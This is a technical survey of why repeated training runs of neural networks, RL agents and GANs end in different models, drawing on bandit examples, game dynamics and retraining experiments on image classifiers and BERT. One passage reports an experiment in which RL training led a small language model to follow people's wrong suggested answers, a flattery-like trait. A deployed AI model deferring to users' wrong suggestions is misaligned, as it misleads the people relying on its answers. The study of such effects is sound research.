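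### Why many minima leave run-to-run stability open

Two training runs can both reach a minimum and still produce different networks. Some differences don't change the function the network computes, such as swapping two units in a hidden layer along with all their weights. Others affect what the network does with new inputs.

Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the two inputs are equal in every training example, and the right answer is their common value. Any two weights that add up to 1 then give zero loss. Both weights always have the same gradient, so training moves them by the same amount and never changes the difference between them. A run that starts from the weights 0.3 and −0.1 ends at 0.7 and 0.3, while a run that starts from −0.2 and 0.4 ends at 0.2 and 0.8. Both models fit the training data perfectly, but for a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first outputs 0.7 and the second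 0.2.

This landscape is a smooth, straight valley, and both runs reach the bottom. The loss is the same everywhere along the valley floor, so longer training cannot bring the runs together. The seed determines where on the floor each run ends up.

*Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) makes the general point that a model's average loss over training data does not determine its performance on differently distributed data. According to *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), this happens in many practical applications, where the random seed determines important aspects of a model's behavior.

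Training can also be sensitive to tiny disturbances. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a partly trained network, altered one copy slightly and trained both on the same data in the same order. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to send the copies to different minima. This sensitivity faded quickly as training went on. So the mathematics predicts that supervised learning will reliably lower the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that two runs will reach the same minimum.

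### When the learner produces its own data

Reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward

J(θ) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where the expectation is over the states and actions that occur when the policy with parameters θ is in control. In supervised learning, θ affects only how well the network does on the data. Here it also affects which data there are.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a formula for the gradient of this objective:

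∇J(θ) = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s, a).

In it, d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there, and Q(s, a) is the reward it can expect from then on. The term for how a change in θ alters d(s) cancels out, so an agent can estimate the gradient by following its current policy and recording the rewards. Sutton and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including step sizes that shrink suitably, such a method converges to a point where the gradient is zero.

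This is much like the guarantee for supervised learning, because for a given environment J is also a fixed landscape that policy-gradient methods climb. But the agent learns about the landscape only through its own actions. If it has almost stopped taking an action, it gets almost no evidence about it, even if that action is the best one.

The simplest setting for studying this is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which the learner repeatedly chooses among arms with unknown average payouts. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5. A learner tries each arm once, then commits to the one that did better, choosing at random if they tied. B wins outright with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The arms tie with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.50, and half of the ties go to B. The learner therefore settles on the worse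 arm in 20% + 25% = 45% of runs, and it never corrects this because it no longer tries A.

Two independent runs of this learner end on different arms with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, or 49.5%. A supervised learner given a file with one recorded result for each arm would have equally poor evidence. But every run would read the same file, so unless the results were tied, all runs would choose the same arm, even if it was the wrong one.

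Early luck matters less if the learner tries each arm more times before committing to one. It would choose the worse arm in about 8% of runs after 100 tries of each, and in a few runs per million after 1,000 tries of each.

Practical methods shift their probabilities gradually, but some can still get stuck on a worse action. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied a problem in which one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, so the only randomness is in the learner's choices. They used natural policy gradient, which makes large updates after rare actions. Like many RL methods, it subtracts a baseline from each reward and makes the chosen action more probable if the result is positive. They set the baseline to −1, so even a reward of 0 counted as +1, and choosing either arm made it more probable. At three increasing step sizes, 5, 14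 and 22 out of 100 runs ended on the worse arm.

Chung and colleagues call this a vicious cycle, in which bad updates worsen the policy and so lead to more bad updates. They prove that with any fixed negative baseline, the learner has some chance of choosing the worse arm forever. A baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem in this example, as does ensuring that the learner keeps trying every arm often enough.

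Ordinary policy gradient is safer in the long run. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) shows that its standard form reacts too slowly to a streak of bad choices to get stuck making them forever. *Small steps no more* (2025) shows that it eventually finds the best arm at any constant step size, though this may take longer than anyone trains. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers two nearly equal good arms among many much worse ones. The learner soon abandons the bad arms, but unless the step size is very small, it also picks one of the two good arms more or less at random and gives it nearly all the probability. Correcting that choice may then take a very long time.

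According to Lattimore's analysis, the step size may have to be as small as the square of the gap between the two best arms, up to a constant factor. For a gap of 0.1 that means around 0.01, whereas with only two arms a step size slightly below 0.1 is enough. Lattimore proves this for a continuous-time version of the method, and believes, but has not proved, that this version approximates the usual one well.

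### What the reward leaves open

Chance has even more influence when two kinds of behaviour earn the same reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, a post by the AI safety research group Geodesic, examines a learner with two equally good actions and one worse one. Policy gradient changes each action's score in proportion to the action's probability times its advantage, which is how much better the action does than average. The two good actions have the same advantage, so the score of the more probable one grows faster. Geodesic proves that the ratio of their probabilities keeps increasing. If the two start out equally probable, the first few random choices decide which one pulls ahead. Larger batches and smaller steps reduce the spread between runs.

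Training amplifies a difference here, whereas in the supervised example with two equal inputs it preserved the random difference between the weights. If two labels were equally common for the same input in a fixed dataset, training a classifier on it would pull the predicted probabilities back towards 50% each, where the average loss is lowest. When both actions give the same reward, the reward does not pull their probabilities back towards 50%.

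Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an equation for what happens to traits that the reward ignores. Let s be a score for how strongly an output shows some trait, such as flattery, and let ω be the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Then the average level of the trait changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s),

the covariance of ω and s. The trait becomes more common if the outputs that gain probability tend to have more of it. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

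Soubki and colleagues tested it on a small language model that answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions. Each prompt included another person's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is right twice as often as a random guess, so following it was a good way for a weak model to earn reward.

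The equation tracked these changes closely, but it can account for each change only after it has happened, because calculating ω requires the model from after the training step. Its derivation doesn't involve reward, so it holds for any training that shifts probability from some outputs to others. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

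### Learning from one's own estimates

RL methods that estimate future reward often have a further source of instability, called bootstrapping. They train each estimate toward the reward just received plus the network's own estimate for the next state, rather than toward the total reward that eventually follows the action. The target therefore changes whenever the weights change, unlike a label in a supervised dataset, which stays fixed during training.

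A small example shows how training can diverge. An agent moves from state 1 to state 2, and then the episode ends. The agent estimates the value of state 1 as w and that of state 2 as 2w. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight is 0. With γ = 0.9, the target for state 1 is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is further from zero than the estimate w. At a step size of 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × (1.8w − w) = 0.08w to the weight. After 100 such updates, a weight of 1 grows to about 2,200.

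The error shrinks if the agent also learns from the step out of state 2, where the target is 0. That update multiplies w by 0.6, so the two updates together reduce w by about 35%. The estimate grows without bound only if the training data contain state 1 much more often than state 2, which cannot happen when the agent learns from complete episodes of its own behaviour.

Researchers call this combination the "deadly triad": estimates that share weights between states, bootstrapping, and data from a different policy than the one being learned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that the triad can cause divergence even in small problems without a deep network, and that deep Q-learning, which trains a network on stored past experience, has all three ingredients. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, attributes the problem to bootstrapping, because bootstrapping methods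 typically do not minimise any fixed objective. Without a fixed objective, the guarantee for small steps does not apply. The triad does not always cause divergence, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) examines when it does in practice.

Sutton and colleagues describe a related weakness of methods that always take the action with the highest estimated value. If the estimates for two actions are 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny change can reverse the choice. A supervised classifier's top label can flip in the same way without altering the training set, whereas in RL the flip can change what the agent experiences next.

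Some RL methods do not use bootstrapping. Soubki and colleagues trained their language model by having it write several answers to each prompt and comparing the rewards of the complete answers. Early luck can still influence such training, but the deadly triad cannot arise because it requires bootstrapping.

### How deviations add up in use

Small differences between two trained policies can become large in use. Suppose a manufacturer retrains a policy, and the new version chooses differently from the old one in 1% of situations. If each step of a mission has an independent 1% chance of a different choice, the chance of at least one different choice in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

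The same calculation applies to two classifiers that label 100 separate photographs, but each disagreement between them affects only one photograph. When two vehicles choose differently, they end up in different places and receive different sensor readings, so the rest of their missions may have little in common. A 1% difference between policies can therefore make most missions differ.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to errors by language models. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects an error, its chance of completing t steps without error is pᵗ. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls to about half after 69 steps, and at 99.9%, after 693. A small gain in per-step accuracy can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

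In tests of real language models, Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors made later ones more likely. They gave each model a list of words with a number for each, then asked it to keep a running total as they named one word after another. The error rate rose as the task went on. To find out why, they put wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, and the models then made more mistakes. They suggest that next-token training is responsible, because a model that learns to continue a text plausibly may continue a text full of errors with another error. Wrong totals in the record did not have this effect on models that reasoned at length before answering.

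They suggest that the cause is training on fixed text. The same difficulty arises when supervised learning trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the policy's actions determine what it observes next. This violates the usual assumption that inputs are drawn independently from the same source, and often leads to poor performance.

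### GANs as a game between two networks

A GAN has no single quantity that both networks try to lower. Training adjusts the generator's parameters θ to lower, and the discriminator's parameters ψ to raise, the same objective:

V(θ, ψ) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))].

Updating either network in a GAN changes the other's loss surface. The goal is a Nash equilibrium, where neither network can do better by changing alone. In the ideal case, the generator's images at that equilibrium have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator can only guess which are real.

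The simplest such game has one number for each player. One player changes x to make the product xy smaller, and the other changes y to make it larger. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take a step of size h at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

Squaring x′ and y′ and adding the results gives x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²), since the mixed terms cancel. With h = 0.1, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step. From (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and keep spiralling slowly outward. After 100 steps, the squared distance is 2.7 times its starting value. With smaller steps, the distance grows more slowly but still grows at every step. If both players minimised x² + y² instead, the same step size would shrink the squared distance by 36% per step.

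This game has no randomness. Two runs from the same start follow exactly the same spiral, so training is repeatable even though it never converges. But the result depends on when training stops. With a step size of 0.1, stopping 16 steps later gives a point about a quarter of a turn further around the spiral.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018) showed in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* that a very small GAN behaves this way. In their Dirac-GAN, every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by ψ. For one choice of loss, this is exactly the game xy. They proved that with simultaneous steps, the distance from the equilibrium grows whatever the step size, including with the usual GAN loss. When the two networks took turns, the parameters circled the equilibrium without getting closer. The generator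 overshoots because the discriminator's slope is steepest just when the generator's output reaches 0.

The example is unusual because all its data sit at one point. Earlier work had proved that GAN training converges near the equilibrium if the data are spread out in every direction. But Mescheder and colleagues argue that photographs are more like the single point. Almost any random arrangement of pixels looks like noise, so real images fill only a thin slice of the space of possible images.

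*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) studies games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, such as matching pennies, where two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. Each player gradually shifts towards options that have given high payoffs. The paper proves that this learning is chaotic when tracked through the players' accumulated payoffs, meaning that tiny differences in starting point grow exponentially. The time a tiny gap takes to double is at most of order 1/ε², where ε is the step size. The xy game scales in the same way, with any gap doubling in about 139 steps of size 0.1, or 13,900 steps of size 0.01.

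Cheung and Piliouras call their result about chaos a cautionary tale for GANs, but they proved it for simple games, not neural networks. Chaos doesn't make training random. If engineers reproduce the starting point and every operation exactly, they get the same result each time, but a small error may grow. Kwok and colleagues found that supervised training can also be very sensitive to small changes early on, although the distance between their networks did not grow exponentially.

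### How gradient penalties restore convergence

In the xy game, a fairly simple penalty on large values of y can stop the outward spiral. Subtracting (λ/2)y² from what the second player tries to maximise changes that player's update to y′ = y + h(x − λy), and the extra term damps the motion. With h = 0.1 and λ = 1, the squared distance from the origin shrinks by about 9% per step in the long run.

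For a full GAN, the corresponding penalty applies to steep slopes in the discriminator around the data, so that its gradients stop moving a generator that already matches the data. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training with such a penalty converges locally for general GANs, meaning that it converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium. The proof also requires small steps and some technical conditions. It covers a penalty on the slope at either real images (R1) or generated images (R2).

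In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) extended the result to a loss that scores each generated image relative to a real one. This loss counters mode collapse, in which a generator can do well under the ordinary loss by producing only a few kinds of image. Huang and colleagues proved that training with it does not always converge without a penalty. With R1 or R2, it has the same local convergence guarantee as an ordinary GAN.

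In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the local guarantee was not enough to keep training stable. They trained on images made from three handwritten digits, with 1,000 possible combinations. With R1 alone, training broke down quickly under both losses. With both penalties, training was stable, and the generator produced 693 of the combinations under the ordinary loss and all 1,000 under the relative loss. They explain that a new generator's images are far from the real ones, so a penalty at real images does little to control the discriminator near the generated images.

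The resulting model, R3GAN, produced better images than StyleGAN2, an earlier leading GAN, without StyleGAN2's collection of tricks. This weakens the case that GAN training is hopelessly unstable. But two well-behaved training runs may still produce different generators, just as the two supervised models disagreed even though both had reached a minimum.

### Diffusion models and language models have ordinary losses

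The mathematics does not put all generative models in the same class as GANs. A diffusion model minimises

L(θ) = E‖ε − ε_θ(ax + bε)‖²,

where ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise ε in the image. The program draws new noise at every step, but the probabilities behind those draws never depend on θ. The landscape is fixed, as in supervised learning, and the random draws only make the estimate of its slope noisier.

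For the main training phase of a language model, the loss is

L(θ) = −(1/M) Σ log p_θ(next token | preceding text),

averaged over the M positions in a fixed collection of text. This is the loss of a classifier whose labels are the tokens of the vocabulary. A variational autoencoder also has an ordinary loss, since the random numbers in its training come from a fixed bell curve and its two networks share one goal.

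The small-step guarantee applies to all these models as it does to an image classifier, with the same caveats about noise and curvature, and their runs can also end in different minima. The same theory covers models with a fixed loss whether they generate images or label them. GANs and RL agents need separate treatment because GANs are trained as a game between two networks and RL agents collect their own data.

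The next-token loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training data. If 70% of the texts that begin in a certain way continue with "yes" and the rest with "no", the model minimizes the loss by giving "yes" a probability of exactly 0.7. A model trained on fixed data can therefore give different answers to the same prompt when its outputs are sampled.

Rewards tend to have the opposite effect. If a policy chooses arm A from the earlier example with probability q, its expected reward is 0.6q + 0.5(1 − q) = 0.5 + 0.1q, which is highest at q = 1. The best policy therefore always chooses A, even though A is only slightly better. But Sutton and colleagues note that the best policy often involves chance, for instance when an agent cannot fully observe its situation. Still, by this reasoning, the reward-based phase of a chatbot's training should make its answers less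 varied, whereas one would expect more variety if RL were inherently the less deterministic method.

### What small models cannot show about large networks

Most of these results concern problems with only a few adjustable numbers. In a bandit problem each arm has its own score, whereas a network uses the same weights in every situation, so what it learns in one can improve or worsen its behavior in another. Geodesic says that its toy models do not prove that the same effects occur in language models.

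The theory has been wrong about practice in both directions. Mescheder and colleagues showed that WGAN-GP, a popular type of GAN, fails to converge on their two-parameter example, but they acknowledge that people have used it successfully on real images. Huang and colleagues found that R1, which has a proof of local convergence, failed when they trained from scratch. A local guarantee applies only near an equilibrium, and nobody knows in advance how close a large network must be for it to hold.

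Large models also rarely start RL from random weights. Kwok and colleagues found that networks with a first phase of training were orders of magnitude more stable than new ones, although more of that training made some language models less stable. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* reports that RL changed the weights of 13 language models so regularly that early snapshots could predict later ones. Extrapolating from a short initial stretch preserved over 96% of the reasoning performance. These runs were far more orderly than the bandit examples would suggest, but different seeds can still lead to different straight paths.

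The design of the reward may matter more than whether there is one. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, an exploratory project, Zhong (2026) let a small language model grade its own answers. All 60 runs ended somewhat differently, even though they started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order. A reward for correct arithmetic leaves much less room for such differences, since the model cannot change what counts as correct.

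The equations also don't provide the values an engineer would need to predict run-to-run stability. They depend on quantities such as K, which changes during training, and the gap between the best strategies, which nobody knows beforehand. The equations can identify ways two runs might drift apart, but measuring how far apart they end up requires training the same system several times and comparing the results.

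## Retraining supervised networks

Researchers measure run-to-run stability by training the same network many times and changing only one thing, such as the random seed, the hardware or a single bit of one starting weight. The data, network design and training settings stay the same, so any difference between the trained networks comes from that change.

Researchers usually compare retrained networks by the standard deviation of their accuracy, which measures how widely the scores spread, and by their disagreement rate, which is the share of test inputs on which two networks give different answers. Networks with the same accuracy can still give different answers on many inputs. For example, two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time may agree on every image, or may disagree on 20% of them if they never get the same image wrong.

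A retraining experiment can show that networks behave alike, but not that they are right, because they may all share the same mistake. It is practical only for networks that take little compute to train dozens of times, so most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers. A few runs can also miss rare failures. If one run in 50 goes badly wrong, 16 runs have a 72% chance of including no such failure.

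### Changing a single bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) investigated which source of chance matters most. They trained a 14-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. For each source of chance, they trained 100 networks, varying only that source. Accuracy averaged about 90%.

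| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (percentage points) | Disagreement between two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of the examples | 0.25 | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Order of GPU arithmetic | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| All of these | 0.26 | 10.7% |
| One bit of one starting weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |

The last row comes from their search for the smallest change with the full effect. They picked one weight in the first layer at random and changed it to the next number that the 32-bit format can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such pair, the networks' accuracies were 41.27% and 30.85% after three passes through the data, and 90.12% and 90.0% by the end of training. But across the 100 one-bit runs, two networks still disagreed on about one image in ten.

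The sources of randomness have nearly equal effects because each changes the weights slightly and training then amplifies the change. Removing three of the four sources therefore barely reduces the variation between runs.

Summers and Dinneen found the same pattern in a small language model and in a classifier trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. On handwritten digits, an easier task, a one-bit change led to disagreement on only 0.30% of images, compared with 0.56% when everything varied.

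Linear models, which have no hidden layers, all gave the same answers on every test image after one-bit changes. Training became unstable when Summers and Dinneen added just one hidden layer. Both kinds of model learned from the same labelled data, so supervised learning was not enough to make training stable. The linear models were stable because their loss has a single lowest value that every run approaches along nearly the same path.

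Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, repeated the experiment by multiplying one weight by 1.001. After 128 passes through the data, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, while networks with different seeds disagreed on 5.19%. In short training runs, changing the one weight had less effect than changing the seed, so the difference takes time to grow.

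More recently, researchers have studied when this sensitivity arises and what reduces it. In the experiment with copied networks described earlier, Kwok and colleagues measured the loss at points on a straight line between the two trained sets of weights. If the loss rises in between, the networks lie in separate valleys of the loss landscape. Wider networks, shallower networks and a more gradual increase in step size at the start of training all made divergence less likely, but even all three together did not eliminate it.

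This sensitivity faded quickly in the networks that Kwok and colleagues trained. However, Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for the first 50 of 500 passes before letting them differ, and still saw nearly the full spread in accuracy. The results may be compatible, because Summers and Dinneen kept adding new randomness for the remaining 450 passes, while Kwok and colleagues disturbed each network once. Two networks can also lie in the same valley and still classify borderline images differently.

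### Fixed seeds and different machines

Many developers fix the random seed and expect training to produce the same model each time. In *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) tested this expectation with 2,304 training runs of six image classifiers. They made 16 runs in each setting on identical hardware, first without fixing the seeds and then with fixed seeds.

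Without fixed seeds, the accuracy of LeNet5, a small digit classifier, ranged from 8.6% to 99.0% across 16 runs. Four runs stayed below 20%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing. Pham and colleagues attribute these failures to unlucky starting weights. No run failed this way with fixed seeds, but a developer who happened to fix an unlucky seed might get a failure every time.

For the three larger networks, fixing the seeds did not clearly reduce the spread in accuracy. The largest network's accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% with fixed seeds, a spread of 2.9 points, compared with 2.8 points without fixed seeds. The remaining variation came from the software. Parallel data loading can change the order of the examples, and parallel arithmetic can change the rounding. The software also times several routines for an operation and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs.

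Such differences can mislead researchers who train each network only once. One network in the study averaged 91.2% and another 90.3%, but the first scored 90.4% in its worst run and the second scored 91.4% in its best. In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that software alone could cause any variation.

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to several kinds of chip. They trained a 50-layer classifier on ImageNet five times in each setting. Networks that differed only in their seeds disagreed on 14.89% of test images. When the seeds were fixed and only the hardware and software introduced noise, the networks still disagreed on 14.68%. The standard deviation of accuracy was at most 0.1 points.

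They also used TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, which carry out operations in a fixed order. Training on TPUs with fixed seeds removed the spread in accuracy. But changing only the order of the training images still produced different networks, even when all 50,000 images went into a single batch. The order within a single batch doesn't affect the result in exact arithmetic, so rounding must have caused the differences.

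Changing machines can add variation. Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023), in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, ran three experiments five times each in every combination of 13 hardware and four software environments. The environment alone produced accuracy differences of more than 6%.

*Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (2025) reports that retraining TRUNK, a deep-learning system organised as a tree, produced a tree with a different structure, even with the same pipeline, seed and GPU hardware. The experimenters had to find and adjust a sensitive setting before they got a comparable tree and similar accuracy.

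Small datasets make the spread larger. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets found in infants* (2025) describes training a 50-layer network 80 times on a small set of object images. Accuracy averaged 58%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. That is about 20 times the spread Jordan found with CIFAR-10.

### Why average accuracy barely changes

Jordan argues that most of this variation is harmless for average accuracy. In the main experiment, Jordan trained a nine-layer network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, with 64 passes through the data in each run. Average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart.

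Jordan then split the test images into two halves and found that a run that was good on one half was hardly ever good on the other. The best quarter of runs on the first half did only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Correcting for the limited number of test images, Jordan estimated that the networks' true accuracy on new images of the same kind had a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. If a developer trains many networks and keeps the one with the highest test score, its lead over the others is therefore mostly due to chance.

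Errors on different images turn out to be nearly independent of each other. If εᵢ is the share of runs that get image i wrong and n is the number of test images, independence predicts a standard deviation of

(1/n) √(Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)).

For Jordan's networks this gives 0.145 points, very close to the measured 0.149.

Accuracy can be stable even when individual answers are not. As a simplified example, suppose that every network gives the same answer on 9,000 of 10,000 test images and has an even chance of being right on each of the other 1,000. Each network gets about 500 of those 1,000 right, give or take 16, so accuracy varies by about 0.16 percentage points. But two networks will disagree on about 500 images, or 5% of the total. Both figures are close to what Jordan measured.

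The argument holds for well-trained networks on familiar kinds of data. Jordan also fine-tuned two sizes of BERT, a language model from Google, 1,000 times each on a task with sentence pairs. The estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Some runs of the larger model really were better than others, so it made sense to train several and pick the best.

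### Individual cases and small groups

Retraining a network can change its prediction for an individual case, which matters more to the person affected than average accuracy does. Of Jordan's 60,000 networks, 36.2% classified one test photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly. Whether a product recognised the object in either photograph would depend on which training run produced the network its manufacturer shipped.

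Jordan also gives a proof, simplified from earlier work, that links disagreement to the error rate. Suppose that 35% of the pictures that 35% of the networks call cats really are cats, and that the same holds for every other percentage. Then the expected disagreement between two networks equals their average error rate. Retraining a yes-or-no classifier with a 5% error rate would therefore change about 500 answers in 10,000, removing about 250 mistakes and adding about 250 new ones. The total on a test report would look the same, but a safety engineer would want to know about the new mistakes.

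The rule is only approximate. The ImageNet networks that Summers and Dinneen trained misclassified about 28% of images but disagreed with each other on only 21%.

Accuracy on single classes varies more than overall accuracy. In the fixed-seed runs by Pham and colleagues, one network recognised 38.1% of camels and another 90.5%. There were only 21 camel pictures, so the networks got 8 and 19 right, and a large gap is less surprising with so few pictures. If each network had an independent 70% chance of recognising each picture, the best and worst of 16 runs would typically be about 35 percentage points apart. Camels were also the most extreme case among 100 classes.

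Zhuang and colleagues compared groups of people in a collection of celebrity photographs. For older people, the standard deviation of accuracy was up to 3.3 times that for the whole dataset. For men, the false negative rate, the share of positive cases the network missed, varied up to 4.6 times as much as overall. They conclude that noise in training affects underrepresented groups most.

Group size explains some of this extra variation. Only 1,387 of the 24,267 positive examples showed men. If errors were independent and equally likely for everyone, and the test set had the same proportions, the men's rate would vary about 4.2 times as much as the overall rate, which accounts for most of the observed 4.6. For older people, the same calculation gives 2.1, well below the observed 3.3, so training may be less stable for them. Whatever the cause, a manufacturer cannot use stable overall accuracy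 as evidence that a retrained model will do equally well for a small group.

### When the usual test cannot tell models apart

The strongest evidence against relying on average accuracy comes from tests on inputs unlike the training data. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same pre-trained weights and differed only in the starting weights of a small added classifier and the order of the training examples.

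On new sentence pairs of the same kind as the training data, the models' accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%. Any two models agreed on 93.1% of their answers on average, far more than Jordan's rule would suggest for their error rate of about 16%. Their shared starting point probably contributed to this agreement.

McCoy and colleagues then used a second test, HANS, which contains sentence pairs that defeat common shortcuts. One shortcut is to predict that the first sentence implies the second whenever it contains all the same words. This fails for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. Models that relied almost completely on the shortcut had practically the same scores on the usual test as models that relied on it less.

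This problem is called underspecification, which means that the training data and the usual test do not determine which of several solutions a model learns. D'Amour and colleagues examined it in their 2020 paper on the credibility of machine learning. As in the earlier example with two equal inputs, the training data allowed a model either to follow grammar or to match words, because matching words usually gave the right answer.

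Engineers have to think of the shortcut and then collect examples on which it fails, because more test data of the usual kind would not reveal the difference. McCoy and colleagues suggest that reducing the variation may require models with stronger built-in preferences for some solutions.

Jordan found a milder version of the same effect in image classifiers. Across 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimated standard deviation of true accuracy was 0.034 points on ordinary photographs and 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Jordan could not explain why unfamiliar images produce more variation, but a manufacturer should still expect retraining to have the least predictable effects in conditions the training data did not cover.

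### The German experiments with repeatable training

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich, of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, tried to make both training and explanations repeatable. They started with Inception V3 and Xception, two networks of similar size already trained on the same collection of photographs. The networks gave practically the same results on all five test machines.

Their explanations were much less alike. On the photograph of the dog and the cat, Inception V3's heatmap for "toy poodle" marked empty space beside the dog, whereas Xception's heatmaps mostly covered the head of the correct animal. When the experimenters cut the paws out of the picture, Xception's heatmaps stayed in place but Inception V3's moved. In a Christmas photograph, Inception V3's heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "snowmobile" covered nearly the same area. Some of Xception's heatmaps were also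 misplaced, including one for "Maltese dog" that fell between two animals.

Leventi-Peetz and Östreich rate Xception's explanations as more consistent, but they tested only a few pictures. The two networks also have different designs, so the comparison does not show how much explanations change when someone retrains a single design.

In the second half of their study, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich trained a small network with 991,041 weights on 2,000 photographs to tell cats from dogs. They switched on the software's deterministic settings and fixed the seeds of three random number generators. They also set separate seeds for the random flips, rotations and zooms, and for the layer that switches off random units. Repeating the training on the same machine then gave the same weights.

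The same program produced a different network on another machine, although each machine reproduced its own result exactly. After 90 passes, accuracy was 84.9% on a machine with a GPU and 83.6% on one without. With only 1,000 validation photographs, that gap could easily be chance, but the weights were completely different. The first network classified a photograph of a chow, a breed of dog, as a dog with 88% probability, while the second classified it as a cat with 76% probability and produced a different heatmap.

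A second design, a small version of Xception, was harder to make repeatable. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich made its training repeatable on CPUs, and say the result held for similar CPUs with the same number of cores. To do the same on a GPU, they had to replace one type of layer and remove the shortcuts that add earlier results to later ones. They say the resulting network had little in common with the original. Two copies of the unmodified design, trained on different processors, again gave different predictions for the chow, and one gave a probability of almost 100% that it was a cat.

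One photograph can't show how often such disagreements happen, and the larger studies are better evidence for that. But the German experiments show that engineers can do everything right on each machine and still get two networks that contradict each other.

### How to get an exact repeat, and what it costs

Pham and colleagues describe what exact repetition requires:

1. Developers fix the seed of every random number generator.
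2. They load the data in a way that guarantees its order, for example with a single worker process.
3. They stop the software from choosing routines whose results depend on timing.
4. For operations that have no deterministic GPU version, they put the inputs in a fixed order and run the operation on one processor thread.

Developers can run the entire program on one thread as a last resort, but Pham and colleagues warn that many models would then take months or years to train. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich needed 330 seconds per pass with one thread on a 32-core processor, and 52 seconds with many threads. Ordinary GPU training, which was not exactly repeatable, took 18 seconds.

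Deterministic settings can slow training on GPUs because they leave the software fewer routines to choose from, which may not include the fastest. The slowdown depends on the network and the chip. Summers and Dinneen put it at around 15%. Zhuang and colleagues measured the GPU time for ten common image classifiers. On a V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, deterministic training took 1% longer than normal for MobileNet, a network designed for phones, and 85% longer for VGG-19, a much heavier one. The largest slowdown was on an older chip, where a test network with large image filters took almost seven and a half times as long as usual.

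A newer paper, *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, reports that replacing one order-dependent operation added only 1% to training time. That figure is for one fix in one network, so it does not show that exact repetition now adds little training time in general.

Developers who fix a seed must also choose one, and Chen and Wen (2022) point out that they have no established method for doing so. The chosen seed, they add, may lead training to a poor solution and keep it from reaching better ones.

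### Why an exact repeat does not make runs alike

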